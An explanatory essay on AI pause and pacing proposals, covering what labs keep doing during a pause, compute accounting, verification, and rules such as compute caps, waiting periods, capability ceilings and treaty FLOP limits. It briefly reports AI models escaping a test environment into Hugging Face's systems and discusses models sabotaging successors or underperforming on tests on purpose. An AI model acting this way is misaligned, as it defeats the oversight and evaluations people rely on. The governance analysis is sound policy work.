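# How to tell a paused AI lab from one still doing safety research or small-scale training

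## What a lab still does after it announces a pause

A pause in AI development is a commitment, or a legal duty, to stop specified activities for a time. Those activities vary between proposals and rarely include everything an AI company does. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a narrow pause. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to ABC News in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

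Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for the delay. The company wanted better security around the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it. It also wanted better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its makers intend. No incident had forced the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic continued much of its work during its pause. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) cites a footnote in which Amodei wrote that smaller-scale internal research had not stopped and would let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Testing also continued, and safety work grew. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff into safety work, on top of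 dozens moved earlier, mainly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also held back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for capabilities research.

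Amodei argued for pacing AI development, which means slowing the rate at which more capable AI arrives without necessarily stopping it. Headline writers called this a pause, but Amodei did not claim to have paused development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build more capable AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible.

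### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of effect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the model then had dangerous capabilities arriving a median of only two to three days later, though it probably underestimates this effect slightly. If the estimate is roughly right, more than nine-tenths of the six-week delay would not carry over to the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

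Lifland explains in a parenthesis that Anthropic delayed the run "while not stopping R&D". A model's quality depends on the size of its training run and on the methods and data used to train it. Researchers who spend December finding better methods will start a better run in January than they could have in November.

The number warrants some caution because it comes from a forecasting model, and from a group that wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible and so has little reason to overstate the effect of a partial pause. It also covers only the pretraining delay, and moving over 100 people off capabilities work might well matter more. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was considering how much ground Anthropic loses to its rivals, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous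 AI arrives, and a delay can use up a large share of a lab's lead without changing that date much.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that other research and product work also continued. In mid-August, with the largest run still on hold, the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, according to OpenAI's own figures in Fortune (2026). More experiments do not necessarily mean more progress, and some may have been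 safety work, but OpenAI was clearly still doing research.

### The work inside a lab

To see why so much survives a pause, it helps to go through what a lab's chips actually do.

In pretraining, the lab shows a new model a huge amount of text and other data and adjusts its weights until it predicts that data well. Before the big pretraining run, the lab does many smaller ones to find out whether the recipe works. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, notes that developers often call these "derisking runs". A ban on the big run alone would leave all of this preparation legal.

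Post-training covers everything done to the model's weights after pretraining. The lab may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A lab can produce a new generation of products mainly through post-training. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute (computing work done by AI chips) in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had, while OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs later, so GPT-5 shows what can happen, not what usually does. Progress through post-training still matters to anyone drafting the terms of a pause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recently suggested that developers agree on limits based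 partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text. Pachocki listed progress outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

Inference means running a finished model. External inference serves customers and is mostly harmless during a pause, though it brings in money for the next model and a lab may train on some of the conversations. Internal inference contributes more directly to the next model, because staff use the current one to write code, run experiments and produce training data. A lab that trains nothing for six weeks can still use thousands of copies of its best model to develop the next one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company's models were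 improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News reported that METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without, according to Quartz (2026). METR's estimate deserves more weight because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

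Evaluation means testing a model for its abilities or for dangerous behaviour. A safety case needs such tests, but developers can also use them to find where the model is weak. A task with an automatic grader can be used both to test a model and to train it by reinforcement learning, with hardly any change to the code.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, such as which internal patterns correspond to deception. Researchers usually do it for safety, but understanding why a model fails at a task also helps them build one that succeeds.

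A paused lab can also keep running algorithm experiments, in which researchers train several versions of a small model, change one thing at a time and keep whatever works. If they find a method that reaches the same result with half the compute, the delayed run can achieve what would previously have taken twice as many chips. Each experiment can be small, but together they take up much of a lab's capacity. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of research compute in 2024 and that only some $500 million of it, roughly 10%, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to work such as scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. This estimate covers one company in one year, and the share may have changed since. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But the share going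 to final runs would have to be far larger before stopping the final run meant stopping most of the work.

Safety measures also need chips. OpenAI said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. A lab that keeps every promise it made will therefore still have busy data centres and a large electricity bill, so outsiders can learn very little about whether it has paused from seeing that its data centres are running.

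### Counting the work

Proposals for a pause often use three units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and people measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Because chips differ in power, people also count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that many labs have used for training.

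A training run that uses 1,000 H100s for 30 days takes 720,000 chip-hours. An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format common in training. If each chip runs at 40% of that speed in practice, the run uses about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If a newer chip does twice the work of an H100, 500 of them count as 1,000 H100-equivalents and would finish the same run in the same 30 days.

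If the lab instead spends the month on 100 experiments with ten H100s each, the total is still 720,000 chip-hours, but the largest single run shrinks to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A rule against runs above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would forbid the original plan and permit this one, although this one might do more for the next model. Because chip-hours measure a lab's total compute use rather than the size of a single run, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job in chip-hours, along with the type of chip and the purpose, and then weight the hours so that different chips can be added together. A companion post with the same title (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates the report format with an invented lab that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. These figures are not estimates for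 any real company.

### What it means to verify a pause

Verifying a claim means gathering evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false, without relying on the word of whoever made it. A lab's announcement is not enough to verify a pause, because a dishonest lab could publish the same one.

To check the claim that Anthropic did no frontier pretraining in December 2026, someone would need a definition of frontier pretraining, a list of the chips Anthropic can use and some evidence of what each was doing. The list is easy to overlook, but a lab can evade any rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Even perfect records from nine data centres wouldn't show what happened in a tenth. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) treats this kind of evasion as the basic weakness of nearly every scheme short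 of switching the chips off.

The claim that Anthropic *delayed* its pretraining is even harder to verify. In the LessWrong comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and be spending the time on post-training, as it would have done anyway. There is no sign that this happened, but chip readings could not rule it out, because a delay is a departure from a plan, and evidence about plans has to come from documents and people. Another commenter replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle. That is a fair reason to believe Anthropic, but it relies on trust that a rival company or a foreign government might not share.

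How much verification is enough depends on who is making the promise and to whom.

A lab that pauses voluntarily sets its own terms and can change them. Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped some training in the summer after their models acted without authorisation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), welcomed this but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions. Competition makes such pacing difficult. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by carrying on whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everybody slowed down. Verification cannot remove that incentive, but it lets a lab make its own restraint conditional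 on restraint it can see in others.

Many people inside the labs have asked for this ability. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 when Willison (2026) later counted them. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. The signatories warned that automated AI research might outpace human understanding and control, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, though both admirers and critics of the letter have tended to miss this.

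If domestic law binds a lab, the government can demand records, question staff under oath and punish lies, and a company that wants to cheat has to hide it from employees who live under the same law. Amodei wants a federal law under which the government could block dangerous training runs and outside evaluators would work inside the labs. Under such a law, a lab that cheated would probably be more likely to label capabilities work as safety work than to build a secret data centre. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* distinguishes pacing within one country from pacing among several, and suggests that it may be good to start within one country.

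States that distrust each other lack most of those powers over one another. Neither side can subpoena the other's engineers, and the cheater may be the government itself, which could build and guard a hidden site. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict both large training runs and dangerous research. Verification is a key part of it because the parties lack trust. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a credible slowdown would need several labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check the others. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," the company wrote, in a passage that Quartz quoted.

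The tools for checking what a lab runs during a pause are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown is comparatively easy to verify, but it also stops customer service and safety research. States that want to allow either will need a way to tell permitted work from forbidden work while the chips are running.

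## Deciding which activities must stop

The best-known call for a pause left unclear what labs were supposed to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause but did not say how to measure a system's power. OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so no other lab could have compared its training run with GPT-4's. The signatories also encouraged labs to make existing systems more accurate, which is hard to do without making them more capable. No leading lab announced a pause in response.

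The word "pacing" is also ambiguous. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what it would involve, and predicts that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone works out a good one first. By late 2026 the word had at least six proposed definitions, and a lab could comply with any of them and still make some progress.

### A limit on the size of a training run

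The simplest rule bans any single training run that uses more than a set number of FLOP. Labs can still serve models to customers, fine-tune them, and run any number of small experiments. To enforce this rule, an inspector has to know how many chips are working on one job and for how long, and has to notice when several jobs are stages of the same run.

A dishonest lab could split a large training run into pieces. Even a lab that obeys the limit could use small experiments to develop a better training method for when the limit ends. AI researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to a later burst of progress only under two conditions: the limit ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. A six-month ban that allows experiments comes close to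 meeting both.

For this reason, a run limit probably works better as a supplement. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, and a limit on single runs in case someone evades the cap and the tax.

### All compute on external inference

The AI Futures Project has suggested a much blunter rule, under which companies could use their compute only to serve customers, and any leftover chips would stand idle. This would stop frontier training, the small experiments that a run limit permits, and any safety research that needs chips. The project would like to allow safety research, but thinks this would complicate a pause because safety work is so hard to tell from capabilities research. It regards the rule as a stopgap until the government has a scheme that lets training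 resume.

An inspector would have to check that a lab isn't using inference sales to collect training data. Suppose a lab sells inference to a friendly company, which has the model solve thousands of programming problems, grades the answers and sends the good ones back. The lab's accounts would show external inference, but the lab would in effect be making training data. It could also save its customers' conversations and train on them later. The project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on saved customer traffic. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that they comply, though the project says interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

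Even then, a company could generate a stock of training data before the rule took effect. Its researchers could also keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently, which would help with later reinforcement learning because it involves a lot of inference.

The rule is harder to apply between countries. According to the project, states that hadn't prepared might each have to shut down most of their chips for a while, because neither could quickly confirm that the other's chips were only serving customers.

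### A cap on capabilities research

Dean and Larsen would let capabilities research continue within a compute limit. Under a 15% cap, a lab could spend up to 15% of its compute on capabilities research, and the rest would go to serving customers, safeguards and research with little effect on capabilities. They define capabilities compute broadly, to include compute used for any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also serves safety, and for any customer traffic that the lab later trains on. They admit that the definition isn't crisp, but say its exact wording matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from compute that doesn't count toward the cap.

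Under a compute cap, any activity is legal, including frontier pretraining, if it fits within the lab's ration. The inspector therefore has to know about nearly every job: who started it, what code and data it used, and whether its output fed into a later model. A lab could mislabel capabilities work or have it done on another company's chips.

A cap set as a percentage of a lab's compute lets capabilities research grow as the lab does. If a lab that may use 15% of its compute for capabilities research triples its total compute in a year, roughly what OpenAI planned for 2026, that research ends the year with compute equal to 45% of the lab's original total. A cap set as an absolute amount avoids this. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) mentions limits of zero, or of 10% of what a company was spending on compute at the end of 2026.

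How much a cap slows research depends on how far chips can substitute for researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical lab spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research before any cap. Cutting that to 15% would leave researchers with 23% of their former compute. Since 0.23<sup>0.45</sup> is about 0.52, software would improve at roughly half its former speed if labour were unchanged. The real drop would be larger, because the AI researchers run on the rationed chips too. The exponents are assumptions, so this calculation shows only the kind of effect to expect.

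### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a lab may train a new model but may not use it to develop stronger ones until some time has passed. Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. The proposal, which Lifland quotes, would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested nine months. Westover suggests six months, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 to do AI research.

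During the wait, a lab can still train models, serve customers and test for safety. It can also do capabilities research with its older models. The AI Futures Project likes that the public would probably get each new model before the lab's own researchers did, which would give society more warning of what was coming.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how this could run from day to day. The lab saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights at one moment in training, and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint computed from those exact weights. For a set number of days after that, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, since some faults take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies of a model work together.

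The lab could keep training the same weights during the wait. According to annawang, blocking that too would encourage developers to pull fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate unused. The rule would apply to a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for use against that emergency only.

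A hash can prove that certain weights existed on a certain date, but not what anyone did with them. To find that out, an inspector has to look at how staff and AI agents use the model and decide which sessions count as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this, and would drop the exemptions for safety work if those exemptions made the rule too easy to game. Unmonitored chips would defeat a waiting period, so Lifland wants complete accounts of compute for this rule too.

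The wait might barely slow a lab down, though, even if the lab doesn't cheat. If it finishes a slightly better model every month, a 60-day wait leaves its researchers using the model from two months ago, which may be nearly as good. It might also improve its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater". annawang's comparison with the last model to complete its wait should catch most of these small steps.

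Anthropic's 14-day trial is worded more loosely. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the wording in full. The trial bans only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", for 14 days after training ends. Somebody has to decide when training ended, which matters because post-training can go on long after pretraining. If the 14 days start at the end of pretraining, they might be over before the model is much use to researchers. The word "aimed" also exempts research done for safety, even if it happens to improve capabilities.

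Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly small, like slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He optimistically supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself in earnest, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to twelve weeks.

### A ceiling on measured capability

A government could instead set a maximum capability score for all models, or only for models used for AI research. Lifland and Dean call the second option a freeze. All research stays legal below the maximum. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, and adding private tests that companies can't prepare for.

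The inspector needs access to unreleased models, since a lab could keep its best model for internal use. The lab might also train a model to do badly on tests of AI research ability. The project expects auditors to catch this by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks to see whether its score jumps, and by having AI systems search the lab's records for such training.

A lab could also fully comply with the ceiling while collecting better algorithms, data and chips, then exceed it soon after it was lifted. A model might also gain a dangerous ability that no test in the index covers. A single country can't hold a freeze at a very low level for long if other countries keep going. According to the project, a domestic freeze would be feasible only at a fairly high level.

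### A halt until auditors accept a safety argument

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In pacing by safety case, as Westover describes it, a company has to argue convincingly before deploying a model that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, development halts until the company has dealt with their concerns.

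Under this rule, a lab can do anything, including train at full speed, if its argument is good enough or its auditors are lenient enough to accept a bad one. The auditors need to see more than under any of the other rules, because the company's security, training methods and contingency plans all affect whether the argument holds.

The AI Futures Project has sketched a version with numbers. Several assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would limit the weighted average of their estimates, for example to a 1% existential risk per company per month. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together run a risk of 1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup>, or about 42%. The project chose the 1% figure to match a total risk of around 40%, compared with an assumed 75% at full speed, and calls the threshold "enormously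 high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project has put several of these rules through its forecasting model, and two other writers have run the same model themselves.

| Rule | Source | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | Dean and Larsen | About a year until an intelligence explosion |
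| 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 | Lifland | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks until the same two milestones as for the longer wait |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days until superintelligence |

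These are the outputs of one group's model, not measurements. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland considers generous. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid AI progress. Dean and Larsen call their one-year figure a rough estimate. They say a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

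Gould and Bostock (2026) use Lifland's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so it is unsurprising that they broadly agree with Lifland. They say the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be modest because research would continue with the best model already cleared for use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had written earlier in the autumn that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

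The project also had to assume how much safety research helps capabilities. When it modelled a scheme with 25% of compute reserved for safety research, it assumed that this work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly. If the true effect is larger, the scheme would delay capabilities less than the model predicts.

Some support for compute limits comes from outside the group. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simpler model of time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. This result depends on treating experimental compute as the input to algorithmic progress, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. People who expect such an explosion will trust this model less,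 while others may prefer it to the AI Futures Project's model.

### Rationing compute or holding back new models

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) judge caps "similarly good or slightly better", but say they may well change their minds. Their main reason is that a cap slows research at once. A deployment lag has little effect while AI does only part of the research, and more as AI takes over.

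Tadepalli's analysis also supports caps. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, but Tadepalli argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and this compute causes part of the speed-up. Allowing for this brings AI's share below half. If Tadepalli is right, much of the acceleration would continue even if the company held back its newest model.

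Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in November for blocking internal use of new models rather than reallocating compute, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. The best reason for doing so is that a misaligned model helping to build its successor might sabotage the work, or train the successor to share its own goals. A compute cap doesn't prevent this, since a lab could give its entire 15% to its newest and least tested model. A waiting period gives staff time to find the problem first. The AI Futures Project adds that a waiting period has its largest effect if AI progress becomes very fast, so people who doubt that this will happen would give up little by agreeing to the rule.

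The modelled delays make caps look far better, but they compare a severe cap with a mild wait. A nine-month wait would do more than a 60-day one. Lifland and Dean would prefer to combine a cap with a wait, and would otherwise push for whichever is more feasible. That seems sensible, especially as both rules need much the same compute records.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, raises a different doubt about caps by asking whether extra safety research must take compute from capabilities research. Gan, an economist, models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities, safety and customers. In this model, if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by less than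 one additional percentage point.

This would be a strong argument against slowing down if more compute reliably improved safety. Gan assumes that more compute produces knowledge that reduces later danger. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research. Nobody has shown that more compute can substitute for that time.

### Acting now or at a threshold

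Westover argues against pacing by safety argument mainly on grounds of timing and judgement. Nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of doing great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on contestable opinions while under heavy pressure to approve. Westover expects companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Even if auditors judged every deployment correctly, thieves could steal a company's algorithms before it had deployed anything dangerous. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a lab that slows down today has already made a sacrifice.

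The AI Futures Project, which published Westover's post, had made a good case for safety arguments in August. A fixed cap gains most of its extra time early, when models are weaker and the time is less valuable. If staff catch a model trying to align its successor to itself, they need to withdraw that model, which a general slowdown doesn't do. A risk limit also gives companies a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs. The project considered a well-run risk limit the ideal, but warned that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked. Westover answers that the science of risk assessment is immature and the need to slow down is urgent. I find that persuasive for now, because there is so little agreement on what a good safety case looks like, but it gets weaker as the science improves.

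Amodei's position is closer to safety arguments. Lifland says Amodei would rather block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" than cap research compute.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would have the government intervene later. In a 2026 report, it proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications, making AI safer or making society more resilient. Until then, IFP wants the government to prepare by collecting better information and developing verification technology.

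IFP's best reason is that slowing down would certainly delay medicines and growth, while the danger remains uncertain. It notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested faster progress, but Epoch AI's independent ones showed no recent speed-up as of August. People who disagree about whether AI research will accelerate out of control might still agree on what to do if it does. IFP also worries that, without a plan, public fear would lead to a crude measure such as a ban on data centres.

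Westover replies that the Hugging Face break-in, and the poor security that outsiders have since exposed at Anthropic, are evidence enough. A threshold may also come too late to be useful. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has automated coding, it may have passed more dangerous milestones. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up also makes waiting harder to defend. IFP leaves the thresholds to later analysis, and until someone sets them, nobody can tell whether a lab has crossed one.

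*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* takes a position between these. It argues that nobody can time an absolute pause well, because nobody knows when the most dangerous period will come. It recommends limits that a government can adjust as it learns more, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate. A government could then start with a loose cap and tighten it later, with inspections already working when it needed them.

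### What each definition requires an inspector to observe

| What must stop | Evidence from the chips | Evidence from records, staff and models | What the inspector must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a set size | How many chips work on one job, and for how long | Links between separate jobs | Whether several jobs form one run |
| Everything except external inference | Whether any chip is training a model | Who the customers are, and whether data comes back | Whether a customer is independent of the lab |
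| Capabilities research above a set share of compute | Total chips in use and idle | Owner, code, data and later use of each job | Whether a job improves capabilities |
| Research use of a new model during a waiting period | Where the new model is running | Date of the filed hash, and logs of the model's use | Whether a session counts as capabilities research |
| Developing or using models above a capability ceiling | Signs of undeclared training | Test results from unreleased models | Whether a model is underperforming on purpose |
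| Development without an accepted safety argument | Whether work has halted after a refusal | Safety tests, security, training methods and plans | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

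## Setting limits for fine-tuning and small training runs

A lab that gives up its largest training runs still has to decide how large the others may be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, proposes numerical limits in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sorts training runs by their total FLOP.

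| Size of the run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP up to the ban | Allowed after a report and written approval, with monitoring |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free |

The 2026 conference paper by Scher and colleagues keeps the limits of 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup>.

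The ban starts low enough that DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would have been illegal. In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI estimates that a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run costs around a million dollars. Its researchers would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate FLOP before starting. They say they chose a low number because nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model needs.

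In the middle tier, a developer must submit its training code and a FLOP estimate before the run begins, and give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must approve the run in writing. During the run, the technical staff can ask for checkpoints and can halt the training if the model shows worrying abilities.

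An alternative text on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book about superintelligence, lets the developer go ahead if the inspecting agency doesn't reply within 30 days, unless the agency has asked for more time. An overworked agency could therefore let risky runs through. Under the written-approval version, a run has to wait if the reply is late, but either country can also block the other's harmless projects by refusing to sign.

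Besides limiting training runs, the draft requires any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Chips form a group if they are in the same place, work on a job together, or have links between machines with a total capacity above 25 gigabits a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would reach this limit by accident.

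### Why post-training has its own limit

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty can't take those weights back, but it can forbid people from improving them much. The draft treaty therefore treats any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. Without that clause, a lab could resume pretraining an old model and claim the higher limit for pretraining.

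DeepSeek made R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3. According to Epoch AI, this raised the model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest from 10% to 71% and took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Pretraining took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. This training would be legal if the only limit were 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per run, but it used six times the draft's lower limit for post-training.

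According to the notes to the draft, the lower limit is meant for models that predate the treaty, but the definition of post-training also covers new ones. A developer who pretrained a new model with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and then used 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> on reinforcement learning would break the rule as written, even though the total is below 10<sup>24</sup>. Negotiators would have to decide whether the lower limit should apply to new models.

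### One run or everything behind the model

The draft's limits apply to each training run separately. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters (its weights and similar learned numbers), whether by pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify when one run ends and another begins.

A lab could fine-tune the same model 20 times in a row, using 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP each time. Each run would be unrestricted, but together they would use 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, nearly twice the post-training limit. The draft forbids owners from splitting up groups of chips to escape the chip limit, but its article on training doesn't forbid splitting up runs. An inspector could argue that the 20 runs were one, but it would be simpler to add up all the compute a developer has used on a set of weights, and on copies of them, since the treaty took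 effect.

Even that wouldn't limit experiments on separate small models. MIRI set the free tier so that hobbyists wouldn't break the rules by mistake, but a large lab with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could finish a 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP run in about four minutes and do more than 10,000 of them in 30 days. The draft relies on separate bans on research to stop this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) instead considers a total budget for each developer, for example 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP a month. A paused lab would find such a budget much harder to get around than a limit per run.

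A rule could also limit the running total of computation used to train and update a model. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They note that companies now update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one. A rule based on a running total would not depend on that distinction.

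A limit on training compute also has to specify whether it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text or other training material produced by an existing model. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating this data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, according to Epoch AI. The EU includes such compute in its total, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. MIRI's definition of a training run also excludes it, because a model's parameters don't change while it generates data.

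The compute behind distillation is harder to count. A small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", and can end up far better than its own training compute would suggest. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, a student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. The total compute behind a student includes its own training, the teacher's training and the generation of the teacher's outputs. Epoch AI found that policies typically count only the student's training.

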